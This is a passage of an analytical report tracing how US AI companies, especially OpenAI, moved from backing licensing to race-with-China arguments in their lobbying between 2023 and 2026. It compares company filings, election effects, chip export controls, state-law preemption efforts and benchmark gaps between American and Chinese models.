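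CNBC's *Trump AI czar Sacks says no federal bailout for AI* (2025) reports that the next day David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout but repeated that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, in a post quoted by Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said the only loan guarantees the company had discussed were for chip factories.

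Senator Elizabeth Warren was not persuaded. In a letter to Sacks and Kratsios, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she listed OpenAI's requests and suggested that it might be trying to entangle itself with the government so deeply that the public would have to rescue it. She overstated one point, because the loan guarantees in Lehane's October letter were for suppliers, though OpenAI would have benefited from cheaper and faster deliveries. Park's filing, which she did not cite, is better evidence against Altman's denial, because it shows that six months before Altman's statement OpenAI had asked the government to take on some of the financial risk of AI data centres. His statement may still be true in a narrow sense, since a purchase guarantee is a promise to buy a data centre's services, not to repay its lenders.

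### Whether the need came before the rhetoric

OpenAI needed government help before it began to talk of a race with China, as would be expected if the need for capital was a trigger. Altman was seeking approval for his chip venture by February 2024, more than five months before his essay. His public requests for infrastructure began with the essay, which also made the race argument. He first tried to raise the money privately, found that national security concerns stood in the way, and then presented the whole project as a matter of national security.

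The order of events also has a weakness as evidence, because companies that Wei and colleagues do not name were already using the arms-race argument in lobbying at about the time of Altman's first talks with investors. OpenAI's fundraising cannot explain what other companies were saying, and OpenAI may have borrowed an argument that was already working for them.

OpenAI was already short of chips when Altman called for AI licensing in May 2023, so the shortage alone does not explain the shift to talk of a race with China. By 2024, his plans had outgrown what Microsoft could be expected to pay for and what utilities and permit offices could handle through their normal procedures.

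It is hard to tell whether the growth in spending explains the rhetoric, because both increased from 2023 to 2025, as did nearly everything else that might explain the change. Comparing OpenAI's own texts is more useful. Stargate involved far more money than any of the company's earlier projects, but its announcement did not mention China. The filings of March, May and October 2025 all mentioned China repeatedly. The announcement was for investors, partners and the public, while in the filings OpenAI was asking officials for something. References to China therefore seem more closely tied to requests for government help than to the amount of money involved. Altman's May 2025 testimony fits this only in part, because he asked for infrastructure without naming China.

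### Evidence that OpenAI chose the message to win support

Outsiders have inferred that OpenAI talked about China because it would help to get data centres built, but no public document records anyone at the company deciding to do so for that reason. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to make the AI industry a "national champion", and that every new technology sector claims to be essential to American power to get subsidies. After the tax-credit request, a critic in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* dismissed the appeal to American leadership as "patriotic framing". Both readings are plausible, but neither writer reports anything from inside the company.

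The proposals themselves are better evidence. *Infrastructure is Destiny* reuses the central question of Altman's essay, and its phrase "no third option", to argue for data centres. The two options are now places for investors to put their money, rather than political systems as in the essay. The proposal does not discuss the dangers of AI, and the word "safe" occurs only in the name of a Chinese smart-city programme. Yet OpenAI could have used safety to argue for data centres, since the White House had said after the September meeting that developing AI in the United States was vital for making it "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

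The proposal also contains estimates of the jobs and growth that a data centre would bring to each of twelve states. Seven of them, Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, were the closely contested states in that autumn's presidential election. OpenAI did not explain its choice, and some of these states are sensible places for a data centre. But the company gave the list to the White House two months before the vote, and it seems very unlikely that land and electricity were its only considerations.

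OpenAI adjusted other parts of its case to suit its readers. Under Biden, it told the Commerce Department that it supported the goals of the main federal law on environmental review and looked forward to a grid powered by wind and solar. A year later, Lehane complained to Trump's officials of a "regulatory chokehold" on new energy. His March 2025 filing opened with a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders. The argument about China needed much less adjustment because both administrations already accepted it.

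Company executives had also been talking to officials about the infrastructure plan for months before the September 2024 meeting, including about the security concerns that foreign capital might raise, according to Insurance Journal. The public record hardly covers these conversations. Benjamin Schwartz, OpenAI's lead author on the Commerce Department filing, had previously worked on the government's chip-subsidy programme. OpenAI therefore had good opportunities to learn which arguments officials found convincing. This doesn't show that Altman was insincere in what he wrote about China, since he could have believed it for years and begun to say it when it became useful.

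### The companies that could pay for themselves

The need for capital does not seem to fully explain race rhetoric, because Google and Meta used it too, even though they could pay for their data centres from their own profits. At the September 2024 meeting, Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, called strong energy infrastructure crucial to American leadership in AI. In July 2024, two days before Altman's essay appeared, Zuckerberg wrote that open models were America's best strategy for staying ahead of China. He was defending Meta's decision to give its models away, which had little to do with borrowing money.

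Google can afford a power plant, but it still has to wait for permits and a grid connection. Even the richest companies can also benefit indirectly from public finance. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* cites a $1 billion federal loan for restarting the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centres. The shortage of power and permits could therefore help explain why all the large companies began to talk of a race with China, and the shortage of capital could help explain why OpenAI went further.

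This makes the explanation broader but less precise. It accounts well for Porat's remark but poorly for Zuckerberg's essay, and it does not explain why Google and OpenAI used the race to argue against state laws, which have nothing to do with the supply of electricity. The need for capital also did not prevent several of these executives from calling for a slower pace in September 2026, when spending was still rising and OpenAI still depended on outside money.

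## The 2024 election and the new administration's priorities

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, while AI companies were asking the government for permits and power lines. His officials wanted faster AI development and fewer rules, so companies had little to gain by asking them to require licences for AI. Trump's victory could have influenced anything companies said afterwards, but it could have influenced their earlier statements only if they expected him to win.

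### From the Republican platform to a request for advice

Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI order at a rally in late 2023, soon after Biden signed it, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024). Republicans put the promise in their platform on 8 July 2024, and convention delegates adopted the platform a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The Republican Party (2024) called the order "dangerous" and wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Elsewhere in the platform, the party promised to make America less dependent on China, but the passage on AI does not mention China.

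Repeal mattered less to the companies for its practical effects than this language suggests, and more as a sign of what the next administration would want to hear. Unlike the duty to report safety test results, many of the order's instructions applied to federal agencies. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy analyst, told Defense One that the order was mostly about "information gathering". A source at a technology trade association thought repeal would probably be "inconsequential" apart from ending the reporting duty, since many of the order's deadlines had already passed.

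Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American "dominance" in AI the goal of policy and called for an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on 6 February, invited anyone to submit up to 15 pages on what the plan should contain. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech five days later, so companies had heard his view more than a month before the 15 March deadline. NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, lists 10,068.

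### Did OpenAI expect Trump to win?

Altman's essay on democratic and authoritarian AI appeared on 25 July 2024, 103 days before the election. A *New York Times* and Siena College national poll published that day put Trump at 48 per cent and Kamala Harris at 47 per cent among likely voters. Betting markets gave Trump roughly a three-in-five chance. His odds had been higher earlier in July, after Biden's poor debate and the attempt on Trump's life, and Altman may have been drafting the essay then. A well-informed executive would have thought a Trump win more likely than not but would hardly have relied on it.

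Some people in the industry were preparing for a Trump win. Defense One mentions a *Washington Post* report of efforts in Silicon Valley to undo Biden's AI rules if Trump won. On 16 July, Andreessen and Horowitz announced that they would support him. There is no similar evidence about OpenAI, and Altman promised to work with whoever won.

The essay does not read like an appeal to Trump either. Altman did not criticise Biden's order or mention free speech, and one of his four demands called for a global body, possibly modelled on a UN-linked agency. Trump's campaign was unlikely to welcome that. His argument was better suited to a company that did not know who would win, because both parties wanted to stay ahead of China.

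The election campaign may still help explain the essay's timing. Biden had withdrawn from the race four days earlier, so a new president was certain, and a company that wanted data centres had good reason to put its case to both candidates. Trump's victory came after the essay, so it cannot have triggered OpenAI's shift to talking about a contest with authoritarian states.

Meta also used the argument before the result was known. On 4 November 2024, the day before the vote, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced that American defence and security agencies could use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) wrote that open models would help the United States in "the global race for AI leadership". Meta had a more immediate reason to say so, because Reuters had reported three days earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built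 a tool on Llama.

### Between the election and the inauguration

In a December 2024 podcast interview with Bari Weiss, Altman called the Biden administration "not that effective". According to Fox Business, he said it should have prioritized "massive AI infrastructure" and a domestic supply chain, and he hoped the next administration would do so. But he called Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, "fantastic".

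In an interview six weeks after the election, he warned that overregulation could have "huge negative consequences", but he still supported government safety rules for his company, OpenAI, and the few others at the frontier.

Altman also gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration that month, saying he was "eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead". Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon each gave $1 million. Google and Microsoft had given smaller sums for Biden's inauguration, so the donations were partly routine, and they were tiny compared with the companies' spending on data centres. They suggest that the companies wanted good relations with the new president, but not that their views on policy had changed.

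Smith addressed the new administration in early January in a post, "The Golden Opportunity for American AI". He put investment in American technology and infrastructure first, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft offers incoming Trump administration suggestions on AI policy*.

Trump's appointments mattered more than any donation. He made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and chose Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as senior adviser on AI policy. The investors who had attacked licensing as a cartel in 2023 now had allies in the White House. If Altman had asked for a licensing agency again, these advisers would likely have seen it as an attempt to shut out startups.

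### Five companies answer the same request

The companies' answers to the government's request are the best evidence of the election's effect, because the companies wrote them for the same readers in the same few weeks. In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) found that the companies shared a concern with China but wanted different things. The table compares five companies. The entries for Meta and Microsoft come from press summaries of their filings, except for Microsoft's view of China, which comes from a post by Smith on chip exports. A dash means the summaries mention no request.

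| Company | Use of China | State AI laws | Copyright and data | Energy | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The rival in all five groups of proposals | Preempt laws on frontier-model security | Protect training as fair use | New power lines, faster permits, loans and tax credits | Voluntary |
| Google | Named only in a passage on patents | Preempt laws affecting frontier models | Keep fair use and similar exceptions | New power lines and faster permits | Voluntary |
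| Meta | The opponent that open models can beat | Warns that differing rules raise costs | An executive order declaring training fair use | – | – |
| Microsoft | A user of smuggled or rented chips | – | Access to publicly funded data | A better grid and faster permits | Support for NIST |
| Anthropic | A reason for chip controls and testing | No request | No request | 50 GW for AI by 2027 | Stronger federal testing, perhaps compulsory later |

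OpenAI relied most on the argument about China. In its filing, Lehane described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that American rules could help it. He wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that each new law therefore gives Chinese developers a relative advantage. He called this "regulatory arbitrage". The argument works only if complying with a law slows American developers significantly, and Lehane did not estimate the delay.

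He made the same argument about copyright. Chinese developers will train their models on copyrighted works regardless of the law, he wrote, so if American companies lose fair use protection, "the race for AI is effectively over". The fair use doctrine lets people use copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it "absurd" to suggest that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for data. Pigman and Urbain point out in *Trump’s call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech* that OpenAI also had a direct interest in the outcome, because the *New York Times* was suing it over the use of its articles.

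Google made several of the same requests but said much less about China. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only in a complaint that the patent office grants too many weak AI patents, a growing share of them to foreign owners. Google wrote that "we are in a global AI competition", but its main argument against state laws was that a patchwork of them would slow development. So a company could ask the Trump administration to preempt state laws without basing its case on China.

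Google was the most open about linking its requests to the change of government. It complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, which it saw "beginning to shift under the new Administration". It also wanted developers not to be held responsible when customers misuse their models.

Meta used the race to defend a policy it already had. In 2025, it told the Trump administration that America needed open models "to win the AI race against China", in a filing quoted by Platformer. A year earlier, when the Commerce Department was considering whether to restrict open models, Meta (2024) had defended them to the Biden administration by writing about small businesses, competition and the United Nations' development goals. Meta also warned then that restrictions would let "other countries" take the lead, according to The Decoder, but the national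 argument was much more prominent in 2025.

Anthropic (2025) cited China as a reason for more regulation. It wanted the government to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls. It also wanted tighter limits in the "diffusion rule" that Biden's officials had issued in January, which sorted countries into three tiers by how many advanced chips they could buy. Countries in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic feared that smugglers would use these orders to supply China.

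The other companies all wanted changes to the rule that would help them sell abroad. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for more countries in the top tier, while Google objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Companies could therefore learn very little from the contest with China about which policy to support.

### What became of the requests for oversight

In June 2023, responding to the Biden Commerce Department's request for advice on AI accountability, OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. In March 2025, responding to the Trump administration, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would test models and share classified information about threats. In return, participating companies would get protection from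 liability and from state laws on frontier-model security. Lehane cited California's bill SB 1047 as an example of such state regulation.

Under Biden, OpenAI and most of its main rivals had already promised to let the government test their models, as Meyer notes. OpenAI was therefore offering little new in exchange for relief from state rules. It wanted Congress to restrain the states but did not ask it to impose any duty on developers. Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so Meyer's claim that OpenAI did not want federal legislation is not quite right.

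Kwon's letter on SB 1047 asked for federal rules instead of California's. Seven months later, OpenAI still did not want states to regulate AI, but the federal rules it proposed in their place were now optional.

Microsoft had also proposed licences for highly capable models, in a policy paper that Smith introduced nine days after Altman's first testimony. None of the summaries of its 2025 filing mentions licensing. Microsoft still supported NIST, the federal standards institute, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*. It had also supported the institute under Biden's order, when it asked for more detailed guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

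Google had called for less new oversight to begin with, and its tone changed more than its proposals. In 2023 it told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should oversee AI with NIST's help, and that there should be no new "Department of AI". In 2025 it again wanted rules for particular uses of AI and standards from NIST.

Anthropic's position also shifted, though less than OpenAI's. In 2023 it had wanted developers to report large training runs to regulators and submit their models to outside testing before release. In 2025 it wrote that developers "should be required" to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security, but that the government first needed the ability to judge that evidence. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the small federal body that tested models. Anthropic now treated a compulsory rule as a later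 step, but it was the only one of the five to explicitly keep that possibility open.

OpenAI therefore began to move away from licensing before the election, as Altman's list of priorities in July 2024 shows. It probably backed away from compulsory federal rules of any kind later, between his interview in December and the filing in March. The inauguration and the release of DeepSeek's R1 occurred on the same day during that period, so their effects cannot be distinguished by timing.

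In its filing, Anthropic said it had tested R1, found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, and concluded that the government needed to test more models. OpenAI used R1 in its own filing to argue for fewer burdens. A strong Chinese model could evidently support either position, and the new administration had made clear that it preferred fewer burdens. The change of government is therefore probably a better explanation than R1 for this part of OpenAI's retreat, though OpenAI may have found both reasons convincing.

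### Did the government ask for race rhetoric?

The companies were responding to officials who had asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". In *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the White House promised to make the United States "the undeniable leader in AI technology". Even Anthropic began its response by supporting American "dominance and leadership". If they merely repeated the government's language, their filings would be poor evidence of what the companies thought.

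This objection is right about the tone. The word "safety" appears once in Google's filing and three times in OpenAI's, including once in the name of the AI Safety Institute, and Platformer found no uses in Meta's. But Wilfley and colleagues found that the word was still common on OpenAI's website that year, so the company had left most of its talk of safety out of a document meant for Trump's officials.

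According to a Platformer column, Anthropic was doing something similar when it presented AI's dangers as threats to national security. The column compared this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. His reading fits the filing well, since Anthropic kept its request for testing and changed the reason it gave.

The objection is weaker on China and on the demands themselves. The National Science Foundation's request does not mention China. It lists "risks, regulation and governance" and "technical and safety standards" among the subjects for advice, so a company could have proposed compulsory tests and still answered the question. Officials had often said elsewhere that they wanted to beat China, so companies would have known this without the request mentioning it. But Google and OpenAI answered the same request, and only OpenAI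 centred its answer on China.

Later invitations were more leading. The Senate called its May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", and Smith (2025) gave his written testimony the same title. In September, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked companies which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI, which left little room to ask for new ones. Replies to such invitations are better evidence of the government's priorities than of a company's.

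### What the companies got

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The 28-page document was titled *Winning the Race*, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It groups about ninety recommendations under innovation, infrastructure and international policy, according to O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Issues Executive Orders* (2025). Trump said that day that "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised that it would win, as reported in Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg at Meta, praised the plan on television the next morning.

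The administration wrote that American open models could have "geostrategic value", although some of its members worried that China was benefiting from them, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). The administration's support for these models gave Meta good reason to be pleased. The administration also promised faster permits for data centres and power plants, which nearly all the companies had wanted.

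The plan also recommended that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, avoid unduly burdening AI. The commission was then investigating Microsoft, including its relationship with OpenAI. John Lopatka, a professor of competition law, told Insurance Journal that the recommendation was "bound to benefit Microsoft".

The administration's plan omitted the statement on fair use that OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted. Georgetown Law called the omission a "surprising snub" to the industry. OpenAI had said that the whole race with China depended on fair use. Although the administration was committed to the race, it evidently did not accept every request that a company tied to China.

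The plan also proposed more testing than the companies' filings might suggest. Anthropic welcomed its proposals for "strengthening safety testing" and said many of the recommendations reflected its own, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. The administration was therefore willing to accept some oversight when companies presented it as a matter of national security, and OpenAI and Google may have asked for less oversight than the administration would have accepted.

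Anthropic got little of what it wanted on chip exports. The administration scrapped the diffusion rule in May 2025. It restricted sales of the H20 to China in April but reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. Appealing to the race with China therefore did not guarantee success, even with an administration that talked constantly of winning it.

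### The attempts to block state laws

In March 2025, Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Google and IBM asked for preemption the same month. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until there were national standards, according to Axios. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Meta complained that differing state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation.

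Republicans in Congress soon took up a broader version of the idea. On 22 May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. TechNet had asked for a pause only on laws about frontier models, and only until Congress or a federal agency acted. The House bill would have blocked many other state laws without setting a federal standard to replace them.

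The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Nearly every Republican voted to remove it, many of them after state officials and child-safety groups had objected, so the companies could not count on the whole party's support. Trump still supported the idea. In July he said that if companies faced fifty sets of laws, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules", a remark Richards quotes approvingly for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Action Plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. In the autumn, Republican leaders tried again to pass a moratorium through the annual defence bill, but failed.

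Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, as OpenAI had recognised in its March footnote, so the companies still lacked the preemption they had asked for.

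The demand for federal preemption partly predates the election. Kwon's letter on SB 1047 had already argued that the federal government should handle frontier models, and the growing number of state bills would have given companies a reason to seek relief under any president. But OpenAI and Google asked the White House for preemption only after Republicans controlled both the presidency and Congress, when the companies had some chance of getting it. The election seems to have turned a complaint about one state's bill into a request to override many states' laws. It strongly amplified the existing demand for preemption, and it may have triggered the request to make federal oversight voluntary.

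The industry's largest political spending began in August 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and other investors launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its aims included replacing differing state AI laws with a single national policy, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of frontier models. In September, Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

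Brockman gave this money as an individual, so his donation does not prove what OpenAI's policy was. His alliance with Andreessen Horowitz formed five months after the March filings, so it cannot have caused them. By then, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both opposed SB 1047 and wanted Congress to stop states from passing similar laws, and there was no longer a licensing proposal for them to disagree about.

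## Chinese competition from the 2017 plan to DeepSeek

Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Transformer. The simplest explanation for such language is that Chinese developers were catching up. But whether China was gaining on the United States and whether American companies said so more often are separate questions, since a company may warn about a rival that is far behind or say nothing about one that is gaining.

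### Warnings from 2017 to 2022

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS put their names to a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

Altman used the argument the same year. In talks with American intelligence officials, he claimed that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", though the official could have been wrong about Altman's motives. Eight years after Altman's claim, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, two researchers who study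 China's AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that they could still see no sign of such a project.

Other technology companies cited competition from China mainly to resist regulation. In April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. A press photographer captured his notes, which the AI Now Institute quotes. He planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". His deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, made much the same point in 2019.

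By 2021 the industry's lobbyists were also making the argument. A trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google published a paper on the national security dangers of new competition bills. Twelve former security officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. In September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill partly because America was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI".

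The AI Now Institute, which wants tighter regulation of these companies, wrote in early 2023 that the AI race had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an "increasingly institutionalized position". It also noted that China was then enforcing competition law more strictly against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and writing new rules on data protection. This was awkward for the lobbyists because it showed that China was restricting its technology companies.

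The government had meanwhile adopted the argument for its own reasons. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In 2021 the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", and called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. When it closed that October, its leaders founded a privately funded organisation to continue its work.

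Much of this history comes from a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom retold it for Transformer. In that retelling, they trace the race argument through testimony, advertisements, company papers and government plans, looking at who used it and what they wanted. This method can show how early the argument appeared and whom it served. It is much worse at showing whether companies used the argument more in one year than another, because a researcher looking for examples will find some in any year.

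The study also has ties to interested parties. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and supports the journalism centre where the article's author works. Another co-author, Shakeel Hashim, edits Transformer. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and it funded two of the research institutes that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's chip policy. These ties would be more worrying if the article favoured the foundation's beneficiaries, but it criticises OpenAI at length and names Anthropic's chief executive among the people who promoted the idea of a race.

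### Export controls on chips

In October 2022, the US government turned the idea of a race into binding export controls. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and American companies design nearly all of the best ones. By blocking sales to China, the government hoped to slow Chinese developers without having to catch up with or outspend them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the policy, traces the public case for it to a speech that autumn in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security. The government added further restrictions over the next two years.

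WIRED traced the work behind the controls to a small group of officials and researchers, according to Transformer. One was Tarun Chhabra, who later became Anthropic's head of national security.

The rules set a limit on chip performance, so Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market that stayed within it. One of these, the H800, had slower connections to other chips than the model Nvidia sold elsewhere. After the government tightened the limit, Nvidia designed the H20. In 2025 the Trump administration moved from blocking sales towards taxing them. It planned to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

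It is unclear how well the export controls have worked. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that Biden's restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls among the reasons Chinese models might slip as much as nine months behind. Both could be right, because a shortage of chips can hold developers back while forcing them to make more efficient use of the chips they have.

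The controls came seven months before Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing, so Washington was already acting on the idea of a race with China when he made a request that barely mentioned it. Because the government was already hostile to Chinese AI, that hostility alone can't explain why OpenAI began to appeal to it in 2024.

### Why the licensing calls made so little of China

Altman already knew the argument in May 2023, since he had used it six years earlier. His audience would not have been hard to persuade. Senators brought up China themselves at the hearing, and Axios reporters later wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

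Perhaps the argument did not suit his request for a licensing agency. Since 2018 American companies had used Chinese competition mostly as a reason to avoid rules, and they continued to do so in 2023. Abiri records that the industry's leading trade group warned a Senate hearing that year that too much regulation would undermine America's position. Leach points out that industry witnesses at the 2023 and 2024 hearings described AI as inevitable but also as fragile enough for heavy regulation to stall it. The claim that AI is fragile would not have helped him argue for a licensing agency.

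OpenAI's lead would also have made a warning about China less convincing. In May 2023, its GPT-4 led the public rankings, and the best Chinese model was far behind.

Another possibility is that Altman talked about China when he wanted something expensive from the government. He reportedly did so in 2017, when he was asking for billions of dollars. In May 2023 Microsoft was paying for OpenAI's computers, and he asked for no public money. By July 2024 he wanted data centres and power plants, and he was talking about China again. This fits the earlier evidence that OpenAI mentions China when it asks for help, but it rests on three occasions, and the account of 2017 is second-hand. Public documents don't show which of these reasons mattered most, and more than one could be true.

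### Aschenbrenner's essay

In June 2024, a month before Altman's essay in the *Washington Post*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", which became one of the most widely read arguments for a race.

Aschenbrenner argued that AI will give whoever leads in it a decisive and lasting military and political advantage. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "[wake] up to AGI" and compete for it in earnest. If he is right about both, a small American lead is precious, and losing it would be an irreparable disaster. He concluded that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power plants.

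Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on how sudden and lasting the advantage would be. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, a country that is a few months behind loses some sales but keeps its independence. His conclusion therefore holds only if powerful AI arrives soon and then improves quickly, and if China seeks the same advantage. The essay is mostly a forecast, since he was describing what China would do once it recognized the importance of powerful AI.

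Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund is worth more than $1.5 billion, according to the publication Transformer. It gave him a financial stake in the spending he had recommended, though investing in line with his forecasts also suggests he believes them.

Both essays describe a contest between free and authoritarian countries and call for more power plants and computing. They came out close together, but there is no direct evidence that one inspired the other. Altman had been looking for money to build chip factories since January, and lobbyists were using the arms-race argument that winter, so he did not need Aschenbrenner to suggest it. "Situational Awareness" probably made the argument more familiar to the officials and investors whom Altman wanted to reach.

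### How far behind the Chinese models were

Several organisations have measured the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and their results differ partly because they measure different things.

Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score on a scale like the one used for chess players. In May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). Under the usual chess formula, a 300-point lead means voters would prefer the stronger model about 85 times in 100. By February 2025 the lead had almost disappeared. DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so voters would prefer each about half the time. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by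 39 points, enough to win about 56 votes in 100.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single index. It finds that since 2023 Chinese developers have taken an average of seven months to match an American model, with delays ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model that set a new record on the index in that period was American. In November 2025, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had scored 147, although the margins of error for the two scores overlap.

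The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests, in subjects from cybersecurity to mathematics, and withheld two of them so that developers could not train models on the answers. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) describes a narrower gap reported that summer by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm.

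| Measure | Period | Gap between the best US and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | May 2023 | More than 300 points |
| Arena | February 2025 | 5 points |
| Arena | March 2026 | 39 points |
| Epoch AI's index | From 2023 | Seven months on average |
| CAISI's tests | Spring 2026 | About eight months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Year before June 2026 | 10 to 15 per cent on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 per cent |

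A lead on Arena is more informative when given in points, or as the share of votes those points imply, than as a percentage, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Stanford HAI describes the 39-point lead of March 2026 as 2.7 per cent, and newspapers repeated the figure as evidence that the gap had closed. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut that percentage to 1.6 without changing any votes.

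Arena probably makes the models look closer than they are. Many people ask questions that any good model can answer, so their votes depend on style. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their scores by adapting their models to the site. On the harder tests that Epoch AI and CAISI use, Chinese models still trail American ones by more than half a year. American companies could release a new generation of models in seven months, which is little time to write a law.

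The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that China was catching up. In everyday use, Chinese models went from obviously worse than American ones to hard to tell apart from them, mostly between 2023 and early 2025. The best Chinese models remained some months behind the best American ones. The gap narrowed further in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opinion was still divided in late November. One day after Ahmed's warning that Chinese developers might slip further behind, Gul (2026) argued in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China's strength was having dozens of capable developers, while America had three leading ones.

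American talk of a race does not follow this gap closely. Arena's gap widened slightly in the year after February 2025, but there is no sign that companies talked about China less. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap reached its lowest level, and Kimi K3 appeared, within three months of the September 2026 call for a slower pace. If executives' warnings simply reflected how close China was, they should have been strongest in the summer of 2026.

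### DeepSeek's R1

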